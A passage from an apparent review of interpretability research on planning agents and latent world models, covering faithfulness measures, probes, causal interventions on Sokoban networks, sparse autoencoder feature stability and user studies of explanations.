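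A linear map can define a feature that reads only the first number but adds the same amount to both when it is changed. Copying this feature from the "woman" sentence to the "man" sentence adds 2 to each number and gives (1, 1), so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". This makes it look as though the model chooses a plural verb because the subject is a woman, which it never does. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. At 45°, the same experiment gives (0, 0), halfway between singular and plural, so the illusion is weaker. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, false features of this kind can also pass the test with rotations.

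They found such features in real language models. The more worrying case is addition, because the algorithm is plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a model might first record that the units add up to more than 9, then carry the one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found a feature that seemed to record this, since changing it raised or lowered the answer by 10, as predicted. But deleting the two-dimensional part of the state that contained the feature only reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting random parts of the same size. Changing the same signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no theory of carrying would predict. The small drop in accuracy doesn't quite prove that the model doesn't use the feature, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

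The safest reply is to fix the recoding before the test. Single-concept variables make this easier, because if a designer has said in advance that one variable stands for the cheese's side, nobody needs to search for a recoding, and there is much less room to construct a match. AXIOM's position variables come close to this, since their link to the pixels was fixed from the start. But such variables are hard to find in ordinary networks. When Sutter and colleagues allowed no recoding and looked only for suitable groups of neurons, they generally got the lowest interchange accuracy of all the methods they tried, even though the trained networks solved the task almost perfectly.

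## What happens when researchers test and change the latent states of planning models?

Designers rarely fix the meaning of every latent variable before training, so researchers usually have to find out afterwards what a planning model's latent state contains. They can read the state with a probe, check the model's predictions against what happens, or change the state and see whether the agent behaves differently. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

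### What makes a latent world model faithful?

An agent may earn high rewards without having learned how its environment works. To test for this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a faithful latent world model. They assume that an action $a$ changes the true state from $s$ to $f(s, a)$. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder infers when the true state is $s$, and let $\hat f$ be the model's own rule for predicting the next latent state. The model is faithful if, for every state and action,

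$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

and if different true states always have different latent states. On the left, the model encodes the present and predicts the future. On the right, the agent acts in the real environment and the model encodes the result. The second condition excludes a model that gives every observation the same latent state, which would satisfy the equation trivially.

To measure how closely a model meets the equation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of a recorded episode, run the model forward for $H$ steps using only the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent state $\hat z$ with the state $z$ that the encoder infers from the real observations. Their formula simplifies to

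$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \|z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\|^2}{\sum_e \|z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\|^2}$$

where $e$ runs over the test episodes and $\bar z_H$ is the average latent state at step $H$. A score of 1 (or 100%) means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score means it does worse.

A model can be faithful without separated variables. Rotating $z$ and $\hat z$ together changes none of the distances in the formula, so a model that stores the cheese's position as $u$ and $v$ gets the same LRC as one that stores $x$ and $y$. LRC measures whether a model's predictions are accurate, but it doesn't measure whether people can interpret them.

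### Why a probe can succeed when the predictions are wrong

A probe reads the latent state that the encoder produces from real observations, so it can be accurate even if the model's rule for predicting the next state is wrong. Suppose a model has one variable for a cart's position and one for its velocity, and the encoder gets both exactly right from every observation. At each step the real cart moves by its velocity, but the model adds only 80% of the velocity to the position. A cart moving at 1 metre per step will travel 10 metres in ten steps, while the model predicts 8. If there is a wall at 9 metres, the model will not predict the collision, so the planner will not brake to avoid it.

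Perfect probe scores would not reveal this mistake, and LRC might not either. For example, if all the test carts start at the same place and their velocities are spread evenly around zero, LRC after ten steps is $1 - 4/101 \approx 0.96$ even with the mistake.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed the same effect in a version of CartPole where the cart has to swing the pole upright and balance it. They gave a planner the true simulator as its world model, then added noise to the simulator's transitions. Probes still recovered the state with an $R^2$ of 1, while LRC and reward fell together.

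In another version, the researchers kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed, but the probes stayed accurate and reward could remain high, presumably because the planner gets a fresh observation before each action. A low LRC doesn't always mean the model has learned the wrong dynamics or its agent will fail.

### Three world models on simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three learned models. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict rewards, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of latent states. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but doesn't reconstruct observations. LeWM doesn't learn from rewards or reconstruct observations, and a planner uses its predictions only after training. The tasks were Pendulum (swinging a pole upright), CartPole and Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm to a target). They trained every model on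 each task, both on images and on the exact physical state, with four random seeds each.

With the physical state as input, LRC after ten steps of CartPole was 95% for DreamerV3, 97% for TD-MPC2 and 100% for LeWM. With images as input, it was 64%, 30% and 97%. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards from images, so their rewards don't show that their latent predictions were accurate. On CartPole, LeWM's ten-step predictions from images were good, but its reward was only 151, compared with 757 from the physical state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that swinging the pole up takes longer than the 30 steps over which they measured LRC.

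The comparison between models isn't entirely even. The test episodes used random actions, and half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same random policy. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were trained on their own attempts at the task, so the test may have included more situations that were missing from their training data.

To find out what went wrong with images, the researchers trained probes to read positions and velocities from the latent states. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Errors were mostly 0–7% for positions but 3–22% for velocities. In example CartPole runs, the predictions of all three image-based models diverged from the real path within 30 steps.

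A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one frame at a time, their velocity errors rose to about 130%, worse than the control probe's. Supplying the true velocities at the start of each prediction cut the errors to 1–2% and raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC from 30% to 81% when it had three frames. This didn't help DreamerV3, and rewards did not consistently improve for any model.

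The researchers also passed the exact physical state through up to three layers of a fixed, invertible transformation, which scrambled the numbers without losing information. LeWM's planner solved CartPole with no layers or one, but not with two or three. The probe's error in reading positions was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, so probe error can be small even when the planner fails.

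Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This conclusion fits the image-based models better than the others. When LeWM was given the physical state, it solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and velocity errors below 1%, which is close to faithful modelling.

The researchers suggest that the policy and value networks of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may compensate for poor latent predictions. If so, an explanation that cites those predictions could cite something the policy doesn't rely on. The researchers did not change the predictions to see whether the agents' choices changed too. LeWM's planner has no trained policy that could compensate in this way, but it didn't plan with unlabelled variables alone. It earned more reward when a network trained on labelled states translated its predictions into physical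 quantities, so the researchers used that version.

### Probing and changing two game simulators

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied two models that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The IRIS agent learns to play inside this simulation, as *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) describes. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Neither model assigns a concept to each latent variable.

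Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. These are the best $R^2$ values for linear probes in Breakout, along with probes that read the raw pixels:

| Quantity | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

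In Pong, probes on both models recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. Probes on a model with random weights, or with shuffled labels, scored below zero for every quantity. The results for the ball are therefore good evidence that the models extract its position from the image. The near-perfect results for the paddle and game score are much less informative, because a linear probe can read them directly from the pixels.

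Zhang then changed IRIS's internal state $h$ in Breakout:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the direction that a probe uses to read a quantity and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. Larger shifts changed IRIS's predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions.

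The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. Larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities changed, not whether the ball moved to the intended place. The effects were also small: at $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, whereas replacing the token for the score and part of the brick area produced a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. Zhang reports no such shifts for DIAMOND, and the experiment measured IRIS's predictions, not its agent's choices.

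Researchers can also control behaviour without identifying what any variable means. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* describes small subnetworks that keep an agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is causal evidence about parts of the network, but researchers would still have to work out what those parts represent before using them to explain the behaviour in ordinary words.

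### Changing a Sokoban player's plan

The clearest evidence that changing an internal plan changes a decision comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned to play by trial and error, without an explicit world model. The network has 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers, but nothing in the training assigns those numbers to separate concepts.

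Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan with two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either concept could also have the value "never". They labelled the squares by recording what the agent later did, then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's current state. These probes predicted the labels far better than probes that saw only the board.

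The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes switched to a different route when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plans predicted its actions more accurately.

To test whether the plans mattered, Bush and colleagues made puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's state at squares along the short route, and added the direction that would start the agent, or a box, on the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. They used 200 puzzles for each kind of route and compared the results with additions of similar size from random probes:

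| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent had to finish the puzzle, so the interventions did more than disrupt a single move. In examples, the decoded plans also shifted to the new route. These results are good evidence that the network acts on its plans. However, the random additions succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied between probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The researchers also designed the puzzles for this test and changed several squares at once, usually at every step, so the figures don't measure how often changing one variable would alter an ordinary decision.

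The plans also provide a different kind of explanation from the beliefs in the T-maze. "It went left because it planned to push the box left" identifies an internal cause, but does not explain why the agent chose that plan.

### Single channels that carry parts of a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler variables in another Sokoban network with the same architecture. The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which stores one number per square. Twenty channels each track boxes' future movement in one direction, and ten do the same for the agent. Another 29 combine several directions, and the researchers found no clear meaning for 21 others.

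Some of the network's channels came close to encoding one concept each, although no one designed them to. The match is partial because several channels encode each box direction and many others mix directions. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels on 10,000 moves by trying to make the network choose a different action. Changing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for directions found by probes. For the agent-movement channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't cause it. The highest success rates, around 99%, came from changing channels that hold the next action itself, which is unsurprising and explains little about why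 the network chose that action.

In a second experiment, researchers removed the long-term information that channels carry from one step to the next. Removing it from the 59 channels that represent paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Removing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels.

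Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network extends its plans. Plans grow by a few squares at a time, so the shorter of two routes usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the other. As a result, the network usually takes the shorter route, even though its path channels don't represent length. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer route. Without tracing the mechanism, an observer might think that the network compares the routes' lengths. Clear labels for the channels would not have been enough to find this mistake, because it concerns how the network uses them.

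### When one feature has different effects

Sparse autoencoders search for monosemantic features in a network that has already been trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined whether such a feature has the same effect each time it is active. They studied autoencoders with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. For each feature, they collected many contexts in which it was active, removed it, and recorded the change $\Delta$ in the model's scores for every possible next token. They then measured how well the changes agreed:

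$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts. $C$ is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the scores in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Few features had effects in one consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of factual features more often followed a pattern, though usually one with several directions, while those of operational features were mostly scattered. This makes sense for copying, since removing the feature should lower the score of whichever word the model was about to copy, which varies by prompt.

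Features with scattered effects could still be important. In one task, the model had to find certain words in a prompt and give the label that went with them. Removing nine selected features reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on questions it had originally answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A feature can have a single meaning even if its effects vary, just as the same belief about the cheese leads to different choices in agents with different preferences. An active inference planner has explicit preferences, but in a language model a feature's effect depends on the rest of the network. The effect of changing a feature may therefore be hard to predict from its label alone.

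### Do different runs find the same features?

If two autoencoders trained on the same model find different features, it is unclear which set an explanation should use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

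In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result for GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each, and counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other training runs. About 52% reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none. The two studies used different models, autoencoder sizes and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

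Removing many of the unstable features barely affected the language model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones harmed them much more. About 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training. A different type of autoencoder reduced the unstable share to 0.3%, but reconstructed the model's activity less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that this instability comes partly from the same ambiguity that prevents unlabelled data from distinguishing $x$ and $y$ from $u$ and $v$. The unstable features varied between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the model's state. In an artificial example, 80 features each had their own direction and another 20 lay in a shared plane. Autoencoders recovered the first group almost perfectly in every run, while features from the second reappeared only about 25% of the time. The plane itself was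 more consistent across runs than its division into features.

A convincing description doesn't show that a feature is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically generated descriptions of the remaining features could still score well. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that autoencoders trained on less data sometimes had better descriptions than the reference, even though few of their features matched the reference's.

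Two studies apply sparse autoencoders to systems closer to planning. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) looks for concepts in end-to-end driving models. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on a robot controller's activity during 500 task attempts, to look for patterns associated with success and failure. Features that predict failure could be useful warnings, but the association doesn't show that they cause failure. Both studies examine networks that choose actions, so they don't directly test the variables a separate world model uses to predict the future.

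*PhysSAE* (2026) applies the method to networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. But when the researchers retrained the networks, their measure of how concentrated the causal effects are remained stable. As in GPT-2, broad findings about a network can be reproducible even when the individual features aren't.

### Comparing mixed and separated versions of one state

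An experiment that separated the variables of a trained model without changing anything else would give the fairest comparison. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, come close to this. They start with a latent state like LeJEPA's, which contains the true factors in rotated form, and look for a rotation $R$ that makes the observations depend on as few latent variables as possible:

$$\min_R \frac{1}{m} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \|B_a R^\top\|_1$$

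Here $B_a$ estimates how each observed quantity changes with each latent variable near example $a$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the sizes of these dependencies. Suppose a cup's position affects sensors 1 and 2, and a knife's position affects sensors 2 and 3. Separate variables for the cup and the knife have four links to the sensors. If the variables mix the two positions, each variable generally affects all three sensors, giving six links.

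The ideal version of this method counts links. Zheng and colleagues prove that it recovers the individual factors if no two factors affect exactly the same observed quantities and their effects don't cancel out. The cheese's two coordinates may not meet the first condition, because moving the cheese in either direction can affect almost any pixel of an overhead image.

The rotation loses no information, so any difference in performance comes from how the information is arranged. As with $u$ and $v$, changing one mixed variable would move the knife as well as the cup. Zheng and colleagues ran six tests. Three covered image editing, each in a different environment, and the other three covered control, short-range prediction and the detection of surprising events. The separated version did better than the rotated one on average in all six tests, and in nearly every individual run. It also did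 better in every run of three tests that used encoders trained on images.

These tests deliberately favour separated variables, because each test limits a controller or other module to a few latent variables. A planner that can use the whole state may gain nothing from separation, as Klindt and colleagues proved for cost functions that don't change under rotation. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether separation makes explanations of decisions more accurate.

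The evidence for variables separated by design has a similar gap. The colour repair in AXIOM confirmed a prediction about what some named variables do, but it changed how the whole system assigned types. For A-JEPA, researchers changed variables for a robot arm's joints and looked at the resulting images, not at the planner's choice. The Sokoban experiments tested decisions much more directly, but on networks that were not designed to have separated variables. Researchers can therefore find internal causes of behaviour without separation by design, although it might have spared Bush and colleagues having to guess the concepts and train probes to find them.

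None of these studies trains two planners that differ only in whether their variables are mixed or separated, then makes the same change to a belief in both. It is therefore unknown whether separation would make the resulting decision easier to predict or reduce unwanted changes to other beliefs. The studies also don't compare a planner's named variables with sparse features extracted from the same planner.

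## Do people understand a model better when its latent variables are separated?

A semantic explanation has to make sense to people, so the claim about single-concept variables depends partly on what people understand. The most direct test of this is Ross, Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), which used models that generate pictures and graphs rather than planning models. They gave people one slider for each latent variable and asked them to turn one picture into another.

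### Matching a target with sliders

Each question starts with two randomly chosen latent states and the pictures the model generates from them. Moving a slider changes one variable of the first state and immediately updates the first picture. The screen shows how closely the two pictures agree. A participant solves the question by reaching 90% agreement, and may skip it after 30 seconds. Ross and colleagues expected that people could solve some questions by trial and error, but would do better if they knew what each slider meant.

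The study used two artificial data sets with five known factors each. dSprites contains images of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines contains graphs of a straight line plus a sine wave, which vary in the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each data set, people tried three models with five latent variables. The ground-truth model used the true factors as its variables, an ordinary autoencoder mixed the factors heavily, and a variational autoencoder partly separated them.

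Ninety people took part online, but only 30 of them used the sliders, 15 for each data set. The other 60 did a simpler task, in which they looked at example pictures and guessed whether one variable of a new picture was low, medium or high. Half of these people saw a group of examples for each level, and the other half saw rows of pictures in which the variable gradually increased. These are the average success rates with the sliders and with the grouped examples:

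| Data set and task | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, sliders | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| dSprites, guessing from examples | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| Sinelines, sliders | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| Sinelines, guessing from examples | 81% | 67% | 65% |

With the sliders, the difference between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model was large and statistically clear on both data sets. The three models also ranked in the same order as their disentanglement scores. In a small pilot study where people thought aloud, one person noticed that two of the variational autoencoder's sliders moved the shape diagonally, much like $u$ and $v$ in the square room. This person found the sliders confusing and resorted to experimenting at random.

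### Handwritten digits

Another 105 people matched images of handwritten digits, with 15 people for each model and a lower threshold of 75% agreement. With five latent variables, they solved 38% of the questions for the autoencoder and 40% for the variational autoencoder. They solved 51% for InfoGAN, which is designed to learn separate variables without labels, and 62% for a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between its variables. They solved 73% when that last model also had a labelled variable for the digit's identity.

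The last model's advantage comes partly from its label, since people could choose the digit with a button and then adjust its style with the sliders. With ten sliders, this model reached 71%, compared with 35% for the autoencoder. The gap is probably wider than that, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions. They kept 88% of the people who tried the labelled model but only 42% of those who tried the ten-variable autoencoder. Counting the excluded people as having solved nothing would put the rates at about 62% and 15%.

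Solving a question doesn't prove that someone understands the model. Some people moved one slider at a time until the agreement stopped rising, and one said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. But the names people gave the sliders suggest that understanding did matter. Of the five people who tried the five-variable models while thinking aloud, four called the labelled variable something like "digit" or "number", and all five named another slider after rotation or slant. They rarely named the autoencoder's sliders.

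The study by Ross and colleagues is good evidence that people can control separated variables more easily than mixed ones. Some models can generate only a narrow range of pictures, which could make a match easier to find by chance, but this doesn't explain the Sinelines result. There, people did best with the ground-truth model, which could reproduce every graph exactly. The study is weaker evidence about which training method to use, because results can vary a lot with the random seed and it reports only one model of each type and size.

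### Why example images can mislead

In the guessing task, people often matched pictures by eye without working out what the variable meant. The Sinelines autoencoder made this easy because its examples of high and low values had little variety. The ground-truth model made matching hard for reasons unrelated to mixing. A wave's phase repeats after a full cycle, so its lowest and highest values look almost the same, and someone who understood phase could still be unable to tell "low" from "high". A change in frequency is also nearly invisible when the amplitude is small.

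The layout of the pictures mattered too. When the pictures were in rows that ran from left to right, people had trouble judging a shape's horizontal position but judged its vertical position almost perfectly. The rows also made the heavily mixed variables look about as sensible as the true factors. When Ross and colleagues asked people looking at rows of dSprites images whether a variable made sense, the average ratings out of 5 were 3.37 for the autoencoder, 3.61 for the variational autoencoder and 3.41 for the ground-truth model.

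Researchers often use such rows to argue that a latent variable has a clear meaning. A row can suggest a name for the variable, but it shows the variable's effect at only a few settings of the other variables, and viewers may not notice if the variable mixes several factors. The same caution applies to the plots of AXIOM's predictions and to the decoded images of A-JEPA's robot arm.

### Predicting a game-playing agent

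In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do next. The agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables, such as the number of supply depots. The researchers specified by hand which variables affect which, then fitted equations for these links to data from the agent's training.

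For example, someone might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The system finds that the agent has one depot when three would be best, and follows the links from depots to the agent's goals. It then produces the explanation that a depot is more desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The 120 participants were in four equal groups. The first got short causal explanations like this one, and the second got more detailed versions. The third learned only which relevant variable an action was likely to increase, and the fourth just watched the game. After five training clips, everyone predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

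The average scores out of 16 were 10.90 with short causal explanations, 10.20 with detailed ones, 8.97 with relevant variables and 8.53 with no explanation. Scores were significantly higher with short explanations than with relevant variables (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006), but scores with detailed explanations were not significantly higher than either. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, people predicted 68% of the actions correctly with short explanations and 53% with none.

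People rated the short causal explanations higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but not significantly higher for helping them understand. Compared with watching the game without explanations, only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher. Trust didn't differ significantly. The group that predicted best therefore didn't report much more understanding or trust, which is a reason to measure predictions as well as ratings.

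The study by Madumal and colleagues supports giving people short causal explanations that use named variables. But those variables came from the game, not from the agent's latent state, and the agent had no world model. The researchers also didn't change anything inside the agent to check whether the explanations identified the causes of its decisions.

### Explanations from a world model

People can also benefit from a latent state whose variables aren't separated. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3. Given an action that a user would have preferred, this model generates a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to choose that action.

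Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Participants who also saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and reported less mental effort.

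The effect is large, but the task suited the explanations. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each agent in an unchanging kitchen, so the generated pictures probably resembled the kitchen before the change. People could then find the answer by comparing two pictures, without understanding how the agent decides. Singh and colleagues do not report testing whether the agent would have acted correctly in the surroundings shown in the generated pictures.

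### Concepts that people can correct

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), tested named concepts with 705 people. Their models judged whether an email was fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and gave the right answer for 80% of the items that people saw. These are the shares of items that people classified correctly:

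| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy compared with showing the model's answer alone. It did help when the model got an email wrong: people were right 68% of the time with concepts and 55% with only the answer. On birds, people who could change the concepts did significantly better than those who saw only the answer, but only after the researchers left out participants who never changed any. In both studies, about a third of the people who could change a concept never did. Overall trust didn't increase.

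When an agent acts over many steps, researchers must also decide which concepts to show. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) propose keeping the concepts an agent needs to distinguish states that call for different actions. For example, the location of a door is useful only if the agent can first get the key. They show that, under certain assumptions, an agent with better-chosen concepts also earns more reward after a user corrects some of them. But this user can be simulated, so a higher reward wouldn't show that people understand the concepts.

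### Ratings and predictions

In *CausalXRL* (2026), people rated local causal models of agents highly, with an average of 4.63 for helping them understand. The lowest of the six ratings, 4.00, was for feeling able to anticipate the agents' next moves. Madumal and colleagues' results suggest that feeling able to understand or anticipate an agent may not match how well people predict what it does.

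Explanations can also lead people to the same wrong conclusion. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people tried to work out an agent's goal. Two methods that focused on the agent's next action led to the lowest accuracies, 28.7% and 22.5%. With one of them, people regularly mistook one goal for another.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The method's explanations made their predictions significantly more accurate, with no significant difference from explanations written by experts. However, the method is designed to work with any kind of agent, so this result isn't evidence that separated latent variables help.

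### Translating latent plans into sentences

*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) trains a translator to describe latent variables without separating them. The system, Somniloquy, takes a sequence of latent states from DreamerV3 and describes what the agent plans to do and expects to happen. During training, a program with access to the simulator's true state writes the correct descriptions. After training, the translator can describe a plan before the agent carries it out.

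Barker and Leonetti test a translation by carrying out the 16-step plan, having the program describe what happened, and comparing that description with the translation. They use BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of one to four words the texts share. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and lower and more variable in a simulated kitchen. Each Crafter agent was trained and tested in a single fixed world, so the result doesn't show how well the translator would work in a new one.

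A high BLEU-4 score can also hide an important mistake. Suppose the translation is "the agent reads the cue and finds cheese on the right", but the cheese turns out to be on the left. The two sentences differ only in their last word, and the score is

$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\cdot\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{7}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.89$$

out of a possible 1. Barker and Leonetti got similar results with other common translation metrics.

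They acknowledge that a low score is also ambiguous. If the world model wrongly predicts that the cheese is on the right, an accurate translation of the plan will not match what happens. The test therefore measures how well the whole system forecasts events rather than how faithfully the translator describes the latent state. In an environment with random teleporters, translations of repeated simulations gave roughly the right probabilities, but it was again unclear whether the remaining errors came from the world model or the translator.

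A second experiment gives stronger evidence that a few simple translations are accurate. Barker and Leonetti trained agents entirely inside a world model, rewarding them for reaching latent states that translated to "the agent has gone to" a particular object, such as a red key. In the real environment, the agents then reached the right object every time, for all four objects tested. If the translations had been wrong about these objects, the agents would probably have gone elsewhere.

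Barker and Leonetti write that their translations cover what an agent plans, not why. They didn't test whether people find the descriptions useful.

### From image generators to planners

The slider study measured how well people controlled a generator, where they could see the effect of every change immediately. *GANSlider* (2022) gives the example of a mixed variable in a model of faces that might change both hairstyle and skin tone. But if a planner's variable mixes two beliefs, changing it may have no visible effect on the next action, or may change the action for a reason the observer can't identify.

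To predict a planner's actions, people also need to know its preferences, not just what its variables mean. None of these studies asked people to predict the same planner's actions from both separated and mixed variables, so the advantage that Ross and colleagues found may not apply to planners.

The number of variables could also matter. Ross and colleagues tested at most ten and warn that tens or hundreds may overwhelm people. World models such as CausalDreamer use thousands.
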